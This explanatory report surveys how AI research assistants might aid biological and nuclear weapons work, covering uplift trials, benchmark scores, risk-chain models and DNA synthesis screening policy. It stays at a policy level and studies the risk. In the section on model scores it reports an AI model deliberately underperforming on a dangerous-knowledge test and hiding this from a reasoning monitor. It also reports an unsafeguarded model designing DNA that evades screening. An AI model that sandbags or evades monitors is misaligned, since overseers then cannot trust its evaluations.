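# How AI research assistants for biology and high-energy physics could contribute to weapons development

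## What does it mean for research help to spill over into weapons work?

An AI research assistant is a general-purpose AI model, usually a large language model, that helps scientists with everyday research tasks such as finding papers, planning experiments, writing code, analysing data and working out why something failed. Some of the knowledge behind these tasks is also useful for making weapons. A model that is good at helping a virologist or a nuclear engineer may therefore be of some use to someone who wants to make a weapon, even if its developer never intended this. Spillover occurs when an ability built for legitimate research carries over into weapons work. Researchers disagree about how much spillover occurs in practice, and they have published far more about biology than about physics.

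### What a research assistant does

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines an AI scientific assistant as a system that supports one or more scientific activities "under close human direction". The human picks the question and decides what to do with the answer. For example, a biologist whose cell cultures keep dying can describe the problem in ordinary English and ask the assistant to search the literature for similar failures, plan a few small experiments to distinguish the likely causes, and then write the script that analyses her measurements. A physicist can use the same model to debug the software that reads out a particle detector, because the developer trained it on text and code from nearly every field.

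Many assistants now also work as agents, meaning they split a goal into steps, run other software, check the results and revise the plan. King treats these agentic systems as a separate category, though he acknowledges that his categories overlap.

Specialised biological models are built for narrower tasks. Evo 2, for instance, is trained on genome sequences, and AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins and other molecules fold and fit together. The earlier AlphaFold 2 was used to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins. But these models cannot explain a technique or suggest why a culture died, and their users need to know beforehand what to ask and how to judge the answer.

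The two kinds of model raise different worries. In its report *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, Harvard's Belfer Center sees the most immediate risk in language models and freely available biological tools that reduce the expertise needed for misuse. It considers AI-assisted pathogen design the graver long-term danger, and specialised models matter more there. The two kinds are becoming less distinct, however. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) describe general-purpose agents that can operate specialised tools for a user, and developers who are adding chat windows to biological design software. They found little research on how much easier this makes the tools for people without training.

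### Dual-use knowledge

Knowledge is dual-use when people can use it for both peaceful and harmful purposes. The standard example in biology is vaccine research. To make a vaccine, scientists study how a pathogen infects cells and which parts of it the immune system recognises, and someone who wanted to spread disease on purpose would need much of the same knowledge. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes the same point about gene therapy and the engineering of pathogens. The World Health Organization warned in its *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that many researchers may not fully recognise when their own projects have dual-use potential.

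Reactor physics and weapons physics also overlap. Both depend on neutrons, the uncharged particles that can split a heavy nucleus and release more neutrons. An engineer who designs a power reactor simulates how neutrons travel through the core to check that the reaction stays steady, and the general skill of writing such simulations is also useful to a weapons programme. Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, expected simulation code to be one of the main areas where language models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. He also noted that export-control law already covers technical advice about weapons-related and dual-use technology. A chatbot's answer to a foreign national could in principle breach that law.

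High-energy physics, also called particle physics, is the study of elementary particles and the forces between them, mostly by colliding particles in accelerators and recording what comes out. It is a different field from the physics of nuclear weapons. "High energy" refers to the energy of each particle. A proton in the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva carries more than 30,000 times the energy that one uranium nucleus releases when it splits, but that is only about a millionth of a joule. A nuclear weapon is powerful because enormous numbers of nuclei release energy. The two fields share some tools, such as software that tracks particles through matter, and any spillover from particle physics would probably come through those.

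In both biology and high-energy physics, an honest request and a malicious one can have identical wording. A developer who sees only the text cannot always tell a graduate student from someone who intends harm, and a rule that blocks malicious requests will often block honest ones too.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey, such as noticing when a culture has started to go wrong or performing a delicate transfer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* counts the need for it among the main historical safeguards against catastrophic misuse. There are also more tangible obstacles, such as equipment and materials. In early 2024, Stewart considered it an open question whether a language model can pass on such skill, one on which "much work is needed". Two years later, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI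 systems can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, for example by troubleshooting a procedure over video or audio while the user carries it out.

### Uplift is a comparison between people

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Measuring it requires comparing two groups. Suppose researchers randomly split 200 people without laboratory training into two groups of 100 and give them all the same harmless exercise. One group can use the web and an AI model, and 30 people succeed. The other, called the internet-only group, can use only the web, and 20 succeed.

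The absolute uplift is the difference between the groups, 10 percentage points, or one extra success for every ten people who get the model. The relative uplift is the ratio, 30 to 20, or 1.5 times. Both figures are correct, and they can leave very different impressions, as two further invented trials make plain:

| Invented trial | Succeed with AI | Succeed with internet only | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
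|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exercise above | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 10 points | 1.5 times |
| A much harder task | 3 of 1,000 | 2 of 1,000 | 0.1 points | 1.5 times |
| A much easier task | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 30 points | 1.5 times |

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that people with little or no biology experience were 4.16 times more accurate with language models than with the internet alone. That ratio means little without knowing how accurate the internet-only group was, and it covers work on paper and at a computer.

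The invented 10-point difference could also be due to chance rather than the model. With 100 people in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +22 points, which includes zero. Many real trials have had fewer participants.

Suppose the model itself then takes a written exam on the exercise and gets 80% of the answers right. This third number measures only the model, since no person took part, and nobody could work out the 30 or the 20 from it. In a well-known real test of this type, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, according to Bengio and colleagues. The result is impressive, but the test did not involve a beginner trying to act on the advice.

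A model's score may differ greatly from its users' results. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, apparently because the novices did not elicit the models' best answers. A score can also understate what users can achieve, since a person can spend hours questioning a model and redirecting it, which a one-shot exam doesn't measure. A pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), sets a stricter standard, reserving the term "real uplift" for cases in which an AI system improves an untrained person's practical skill enough for them to perform a complex technical task competently.

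Researchers and companies use the word "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several meanings, including OpenAI's occasional use of the word for one model version's improvement over another, which does not involve human performance. The guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main label because it implies a gain, when access to AI may leave performance unchanged or make it worse. The objection is fair, since uplift can be zero or negative. A claim about uplift needs to name the people, the task and the comparison group.

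Search engines now put AI-written answers at the top of the page, so Zhang and colleagues had their internet-only comparison group switch to a plain list of web results. Bengio and colleagues explain that a trial close to real weapons work could break national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, so researchers often use stand-in tasks such as culturing low-risk bacteria. How well these tasks predict performance in real weapons work is a matter of judgement.

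### Novices, trained scientists and state programmes

A novice is a person with little or no training in the field being tested. Most public worry concerns novices because there are so many of them. If a model let even a small fraction of them do what only specialists could do before, more people would be capable of serious harm. Novices could gain a lot from an assistant, but they would struggle to notice its mistakes, and even good advice can't replace hands-on practice.

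Trained scientists learn nothing new from an assistant that explains the basics, and they may score so high on an easy test without AI that the test couldn't measure any improvement. But a specialist who lacks one particular piece of a project may get more from a single good answer than a beginner gets from many, and can judge whether the answer is sound. A state weapons programme can employ teams of specialists and build its own laboratories, so AI is more likely to speed up its work than to make that work possible.

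A finding about one group may not hold for another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a tool that helps novices greatly and experts not at all. A study of mostly novices would then overstate how much the tool helps experts. The reverse can also happen. OpenAI allowed for this in an early study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, by recruiting 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students and randomly assigning members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4.

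*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novices are the wrong group to watch. Its author expects people with expertise to get dangerous help from models first, so waiting for novices to benefit would give a late warning. The post cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, neither of which was the work of beginners. Two cases that predate language models are weak evidence about who will benefit from them first. Even without these cases, a trial in which novices gained nothing does not show that the same model is safe for someone with partial training who is stuck. Bengio and colleagues say that which group gains most is still debated. They also note that data on state programmes are often classified, which leaves outsiders with very little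 evidence.

### Classifiers, system cards and open weights

Much of what developers do about spillover happens outside the assistant, for example in a classifier, a separate automated system that reads a conversation and flags or blocks dangerous content. The classifier learns to sort text as acceptable or unacceptable from examples of each that its makers collect. Stewart said that with an early version at OpenAI, the chatbot would begin to answer and then delete its own words once the classifier had flagged them. He thought classifiers should be more reliable at this job than language models, but he noted that people must first identify problematic examples for them to learn from, and that they will block some harmless requests, including those of researchers who study how to stop the spread of weapons.

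A system card is the report in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, usually at release. System cards are a major source of published evidence about the strongest models, but companies write them about their own products. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers report their biological and chemical tests in varying detail and sometimes withhold sensitive results.

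Classifiers work best when the developer keeps control of the model's weights, the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine its answers. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, every question passes through equipment that the company controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users who run such a model themselves don't have to run the developer's classifier, and they can modify the model to remove many of its internal safeguards. The developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

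## Which obstacles to making a weapon can an AI assistant lower?

Anyone who sets out to make a biological or nuclear weapon needs knowledge, practical skill, materials, equipment, money, an organisation, and enough secrecy to avoid arrest. An AI assistant produces text and code, which can replace a textbook or a programmer, and sometimes an experienced colleague, but not a laboratory or a supply of uranium. How much an assistant adds to the danger therefore depends on which of these a person lacks.

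### What text and code can replace

Lack of knowledge is the obstacle that text lowers most directly. Much of the relevant science was in libraries and online long before chatbots, so a model contributes mainly by finding the right parts, explaining them at the reader's level and connecting fields that few people know together. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and concluded that AI helps people mostly with digital rather than physical tasks. They suggest that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more than a complete beginner, because they can ask more precise questions.

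Text helps less with tacit knowledge. Much of it is muscle memory and sense memory, which people pick up from a mentor at the bench, according to Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*. A model's troubleshooting may save a user some wasted attempts, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, doubts that it can do much more. She argues that much tacit knowledge either belongs to a team, and tends to disappear when the team splits up, or lies in how an institution organises its work. If she is right, troubleshooting tips cover only a small part of what a weapons programme has to learn.

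Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and so create a false sense of security. They think people can put into words what makes a technical project succeed, and that language models can supply those words. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The example is a good reason not to assume that difficult practical work always stops an outsider, but it is weaker evidence about biology, where living material can become contaminated or change as people handle it.

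An assistant that only produces text cannot supply materials or equipment. It can explain what an instrument does or write the code that runs a laboratory robot, but the user still needs access to the instrument or robot.

A model might replace a specialist whom a small group could not recruit, and it can draft plans and budgets, but it does not bring in money or make people trust one another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley especially stresses integration, which means fitting together stages that each need different skills, over years, with whatever supplies are available. Chan and colleagues expect organised groups to gain more than lone actors from the same information, because groups can pool skills and facilities.

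It is less clear whether an AI assistant makes it easier to keep a weapons project secret. Someone can ask a model questions they would once have had to ask a colleague, who might have reported them. But a company that hosts the model can record the conversation and call the police. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, covert programmes typically organise themselves in ways that prevent detection but also hinder learning. Chan and colleagues consider safeguards inside the model less effective against insiders, who already have authorised access to a laboratory.

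The remaining obstacle is intent. A long conversation with an assistant could in principle encourage someone or talk them out of an attack, but the number of people who already want to carry one out matters more for estimating risk. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technological limits have kept bioterrorism rare, and that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. The historical record can't do much to confirm this, because it is a judgement about people who have never acted. If it is true, lowering the technical obstacles is much more dangerous than it would seem from the small number of past attacks.

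### Materials in nuclear weapons, skill in biology

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium of a kind that can sustain a rapid chain reaction. Making it takes large, expensive industrial plants that are hard to hide. Governments guard existing stocks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian facilities in most countries. The basic physics has been in textbooks for decades, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons. An assistant that explains the physics more clearly does not lower the main obstacle, which is obtaining the material. It might save some time for a state that already has the material, because more of that state's remaining work is engineering and simulation.

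Materials are easier to obtain in biology than in nuclear physics, because microbes reproduce and universities and vaccine makers use much of the same equipment for ordinary work. Governments do restrict who may hold the most dangerous pathogens. But Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, judged that biological information, rather than biological material, was increasingly the main security concern. An assistant that supplies information could therefore matter more in biology than in nuclear physics, if people can put what they read into practice. Two well-documented programmes, one private and one run by a superpower, had great trouble doing so.

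### Aum Shinrikyo and Biopreparat

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside a government. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, noted that the programme failed despite the sect's impressive resources and dedicated personnel. The sect did better with chemical weapons, killing 14 people and injuring about a thousand in a nerve-gas attack in Tokyo. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, used key insiders' accounts to trace the difficulties the sect met in both efforts.

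The lesson from Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons work depends on why it failed. A similar group with a chatbot would probably fail too if such work is very hard, but a better-run group might succeed if the main problem was how the sect was run. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, blames the sect's "often bungling approach" as much as the inherent difficulty, and warns that later groups may be less inept. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, adds that repeated failure did not deter the sect. A model could plausibly have pointed out some of the sect's technical errors, though its leaders would still have had to accept the corrections.

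The Soviet Union had nearly everything that Aum lacked. From the 1970s it ran much of its secret biological weapons work through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, struggled to produce an anthrax weapon designed at a Russian institute. The staff received extensive written protocols and samples but could not make the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the procedure to the plant and local conditions took another three years of experiments. The plant took five years to achieve production, and the result differed from the original. The staff assigned to produce the Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site.

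The Stepnogorsk case is important for judging AI because the staff had the detailed, expert instructions that many people fear a model will provide, as well as a factory and the backing of a state, and these were not enough. The comparison is not exact, however. Users can ask an assistant questions, so it falls somewhere between the written protocol and the visiting scientists. The Soviet plants were also trying to produce weapons on an industrial scale, while a small group might settle for much less.

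### The risk chain

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, put this kind of reasoning into a simple mathematical model. Between the intention to do harm and the release of a pathogen lie a number of stages, and an actor has to pass every one. For a group of similar actors, the expected number of successes is

n × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

where n is the number of actors, N is the number of stages and each p is the chance of passing one stage. Sandberg and Nelson let that chance rise with an actor's power along an S-shaped curve. They also assumed that power follows a power law, with a great many weak actors and very few strong ones. If an attack did occur, they found, the culprit would probably be one of the powerful few, even though weak actors are far more numerous. When the number of stages falls, the weak actors quickly overtake them.

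An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are four stages, 1,000 novices who each have a 10% chance of passing any given stage, and 5 experts who each have a 50% chance. Without AI, the expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.1⁴ = 0.10 among the novices and 5 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.31 among the experts. Now suppose AI doubles the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) at one stage. A novice's odds at that stage rise from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a chance of about 18%. An expert's rise from 1:1 to 2:1, or about 67%.

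| Invented case | Expected successes, 1,000 novices | Expected successes, 5 experts |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| AI doubles the odds at one stage | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| AI doubles the odds at all four stages | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| One stage disappears, no other help | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Help at one stage raises the novices' total by 82% and the experts' by 33%. The experts' total still grows slightly more in absolute terms, and a culprit is still more likely to be an expert. The novices' total exceeds the experts' only when the help covers every stage or when a stage is no longer needed.

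Sandberg and Nelson concluded that when stages differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. Suppose a novice has a one-in-a-million chance of completing one of the four stages, as might be the case for obtaining fissile material. Even if an assistant made success at the other three certain, the expected number of successes would be 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001.

The model is crude. It treats the stages as independent, although one assistant may help with several of them. In its simplest form, it also assumes that each actor tries only once, whereas Aum kept trying. It counts attacks, not victims, and no one knows the right values for its inputs. ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a leaflet from a campaign group, says that about 100,000 people worldwide can engineer pandemic viruses, while other estimates are as low as 30,000. Neither figure measures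 how many of those people would want to do so.

Even so, the model is a useful check on what researchers focus on. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, who complain that AI companies and their advisers concentrate on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and pay too little attention to states and terrorist groups. One reason to take states seriously, from Chan and colleagues, is that even a small improvement could matter more to people who already have specialists and advanced laboratories.

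### Are the threat models good enough?

A threat model describes who might do harm, how, and what AI would change. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argued that existing threat models were immature. They examined one in which language models help people find information and plan an attack, and another in which specialised biological tools help people design something harmful.

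Peppin and colleagues compared four studies of language models. An exercise with students reported that chatbots could spread dangerous abilities widely, but it had no comparison group that used only the internet. A trial by the research organisation RAND with 45 participants and OpenAI's study of biologists and students both included such a group, and neither found a statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but gave too little detail for outsiders to assess the result. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies. For biological tools, Peppin and colleagues pointed to patchy training data, unreliable performance and the expertise that users need.

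Their more lasting objection is that all of this work concerned an early stage of weapons development. They knew of no empirical study that linked better access to information with success in the later stages, which require laboratories, materials and practice. They asked researchers to analyse the whole process instead of testing only models' knowledge of biology. They also wrote that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the risk, and limited their conclusion to the models of the time.

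Those models are now very old. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the review relied on reassuring tests from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both companies changed their assessments within months, in spring 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that novices did far better at computer-based tasks with language models, and they think models may be materially lowering the expertise barrier. The finding of no significant uplift in access to information and planning is therefore less credible now.

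The objection about the other steps in making a weapon has held up better. The most impressive newer results are still for written and computer-based work, and trials in real laboratories have had mixed results. In October 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still described "significant debate" over whether AI systems would substantially help realistic attackers.

Sceptics can also point to a history of premature warnings. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) challenged claims from the 2000s that home molecular laboratories were not far off and that people of average intelligence would create new organisms in their garages. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces such claims back to the 1980s and sees the concern about AI as the latest example. The comparison has some force, but a language model can often explain to a beginner why her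 experiment failed, which a gene-editing kit cannot do.

### Screening orders for DNA

Some obstacles, such as the screening of DNA orders, do not depend on AI developers. Biologists routinely buy DNA by sending a company a sequence as text, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Chan and colleagues call this a critical control point because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical object. A supplier that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares each sequence with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If something looks wrong, the company can ask questions, refuse the order or report it. Screening makes one stage of the risk chain harder for everybody who has to buy DNA, whether or not a model helped them get that far.

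American companies long screened orders voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that replaces a looser framework from 2024. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to use certified suppliers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Suppliers must use a screening system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The new machines must refuse jobs that a verified system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.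 The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It is an executive policy and not a law, so a later administration can revise it, and it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reports that Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026 that could close that gap. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers, whoever pays for the research. According to Senator Cotton's office, several synthesis companies endorse it, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. When NTI wrote on 12 November, that bill and a House bill, H.R. 10197, were still pending. Unless enacted, both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI hopes the next Congress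 will pass a merged version early in its term.

DNA suppliers sell across borders, so American rules alone are not enough. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out the 2030 targets of their organisation, the funder Sentinel Bio. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests.

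Supporters of screening rarely present it as sufficient. Cotton's U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, calls it a "stopgap" while the government works out a broader system. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the new policy. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

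Others have built this idea into full proposals for layered defence, in which several safeguards back one another up. Chan and colleagues want the responsibilities of AI developers and others to grow with the capabilities of the models. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) organises a US strategy around prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. Prevention makes an attack harder to complete, while quick detection and a good response reduce the number of victims. Attribution, or working out who was responsible, may deter people who expect to be caught.

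Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would concentrate on disrupting weapons programmes themselves. Export controls force a secret programme to piece together equipment from different sources that may not be compatible, which creates new technical problems that its staff may lack the skill to solve. She would also add on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons but has no system for verifying compliance. She takes past programmes, including those of Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo, as evidence that even the threat of a visit can lead people to stop work, move equipment and destroy documents or stocks.

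## Does AI help untrained people with biology on paper and at a computer?

Lack of knowledge is the easiest obstacle to study because the research doesn't require a laboratory. Researchers can give a model an exam, or give people a hard question and a computer and see whether those who also have a model do better. In a 2023 trial, language models made no measurable difference to the attack plans people wrote. But in a more thorough trial with models from 2025, they more than tripled the share of difficult biology questions that novices got right.

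### What models score on their own

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, a non-profit that researches catastrophic biological risks. Its 322 questions cover practical virology, especially working out why an experiment failed. SecureBio chose laboratory methods with dual-use potential and left out overtly hazardous material. Each question describes a problem in the lab, sometimes with a picture, followed by four to ten statements. To get any credit, the person or model must pick every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in a thousand.

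SecureBio recruited 36 virologists to set a human baseline, letting them use the web but not language models or colleagues. They answered questions in their own specialities and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the experts on this test in early 2025. In April 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored them all. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

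Astra probably knows more than its score suggests, because it refused to answer some of the questions. OpenAI therefore also publishes a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This is an upper limit, since the model might have got those questions wrong. On some tests it changes the result completely:

| Test | Questions | Expert benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
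|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The expert benchmark is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile on the first two tests, and the score of the experts' most common answers on the third. Astra scores either well below or well above the experts on the third test, depending on the assumptions made about some 16 questions that it would not fully answer.

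ProtocolQA plants errors in well-known published procedures, and the model has to explain in its own words how to fix them. No OpenAI model has reached the expert benchmark on this test. GPT-5.6 Sol can still produce right answers as well as recognise them, since it scored 48.0% on another written test, TroubleshootingBench, where the expert benchmark is 36.4%. OpenAI built that test from procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online, so the model could not just have memorised them. The two expert benchmarks come from small groups of 19 and 12 people.

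SecureBio has three companion tests to the VCT. One of them, World-Class Bio, requires written answers about topics that only a few specialists know. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on all four tests. The human scores are less reliable than this suggests, because experts often answered only some of the questions. In the earlier tests of GPT-5.5, the only specialist who outscored the model on World-Class Bio had answered just two questions.

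Many older exams are no longer useful for comparing good models because they all score close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most published multiple-choice tests in this area were saturated in this way, though the VCT was not. OpenAI suspects that two of its own four troubleshooting tests have also become saturated and is considering retiring them.

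A low score is not fully reassuring either, since a model could underperform on purpose. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. Because the model was following instructions, the experiment is evidence that it can do this, but not that it does so without being told.

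### Early trials of attack planning

The first studies in which people used chatbots tested whether untrained users could get knowledge from a model and use it to make a plan.

*Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students without scientific training spent an hour asking public chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. The chatbots named possible pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. The exercise made many people take the problem seriously, but it had no comparison group that used only the internet, and nobody tested whether the advice would have worked.

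The RAND trial avoided the first of these problems. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams of three play attackers and write a plan over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts scored how workable each plan was. Teams with one model did slightly worse than the internet-only teams and teams with the other slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. All the plans had serious flaws.

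This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The main comparison involved only 12 teams, four for each condition, so it could reliably detect only a very large effect. The teams used the public versions of the models, and some complained that the models refused to help. The teams also mixed people with different amounts of experience in biology and with language models, so not everyone was a novice.

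Anthropic ran a similar trial in 2025 and got a different result, which it describes in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of what a good plan should contain. People with Claude 4 models, particularly Claude Opus 4, received much higher scores, and their plans contained substantially fewer errors serious enough to make the plan fail.

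The number of critical failures is more informative than the score, because one mistake can make a plan worthless even if it does well on most of the rubric. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that, in a trial of an earlier Claude model, even the best plan contained errors that would have made it fail in practice.

Anthropic presents its result as an update to the RAND trial and points out that models improved a great deal between late 2023 and mid-2025, which very likely explains part of the difference in results. But the trials also had different time limits and participants, and RAND's teams used models that could refuse requests, unlike Anthropic's participants. Nobody has published a trial that repeats the RAND design and changes only the models, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to progress in AI.

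### The 2026 trial of novices

Zhang and colleagues avoided attack plans and used questions with known answers, which makes scoring less subjective. They chose eight sets of tasks:

| Task set | What it involves | Tasks used | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical questions about work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
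| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Basic laboratory techniques and calculations | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills such as reading papers, figures and DNA sequences | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| World-Class Bio | Specialist research questions with short written answers | 20 | 6 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Programming tasks, including code for a laboratory robot | 3 | 5 hours |
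| Long-Form Virology | One long design exercise in several parts | 1 | 13 hours |

Ten people, most with a background in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered the questions in the first six sets over two months. They alternated between using the internet alone and using language models. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the last two sets. The researchers randomly assigned each person in this second group to one condition, and most did a single task. People in the AI condition could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. Everyone recorded a best guess and a confidence rating every half hour.

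Novices with models did better than those with only the internet on seven of the eight tests. On the VCT they scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for the internet-only group, which did little better than guessing. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%. The scores of novices with models rose on most of the tests as they kept working, while the internet-only scores barely changed.

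Experts using the internet had taken four of the tests, and novices with models beat them on three. The experts averaged 22.2% on the VCT and 31.0% on the human pathogen test. They scored higher than the novices on basic molecular biology, with 32.5% to 25.3%. This may be because trained biologists do such work every week, whereas virology troubleshooting is a narrower speciality, but the trial was not designed to test this. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had up to an hour and a half.

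Long-Form Virology was the exception among the eight sets. The internet-only group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave everybody the key scientific paper at the start, so nobody needed to search for it. If they are right, much of a model's value to a novice is in finding the right source. However, their analysis of participants' written responses suggests that models helped mainly by correcting major errors. The estimate behind that finding is very imprecise, with an interval from about 6 to 67 percentage points, and both explanations could be true.

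Both groups scored zero on the ABC-Bench task of designing DNA sequences that screening software would fail to flag, but that result is already out of date. In 2026, SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards. Working alone, it completed such a task on most attempts, although its approach would be inconvenient for a real attacker. The version with safeguards refused.

On some tests the novices scored far below the models working alone. The best model scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, against the novices' 25.3%, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, against 42.2%. The novices were right to be cautious, and 83% of them tried to verify what the models told them, but beginners struggle to tell which answers need correcting. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

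On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices with models did score higher than the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%. This is weak evidence, because a few participants had found questions from the exam posted in full online and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

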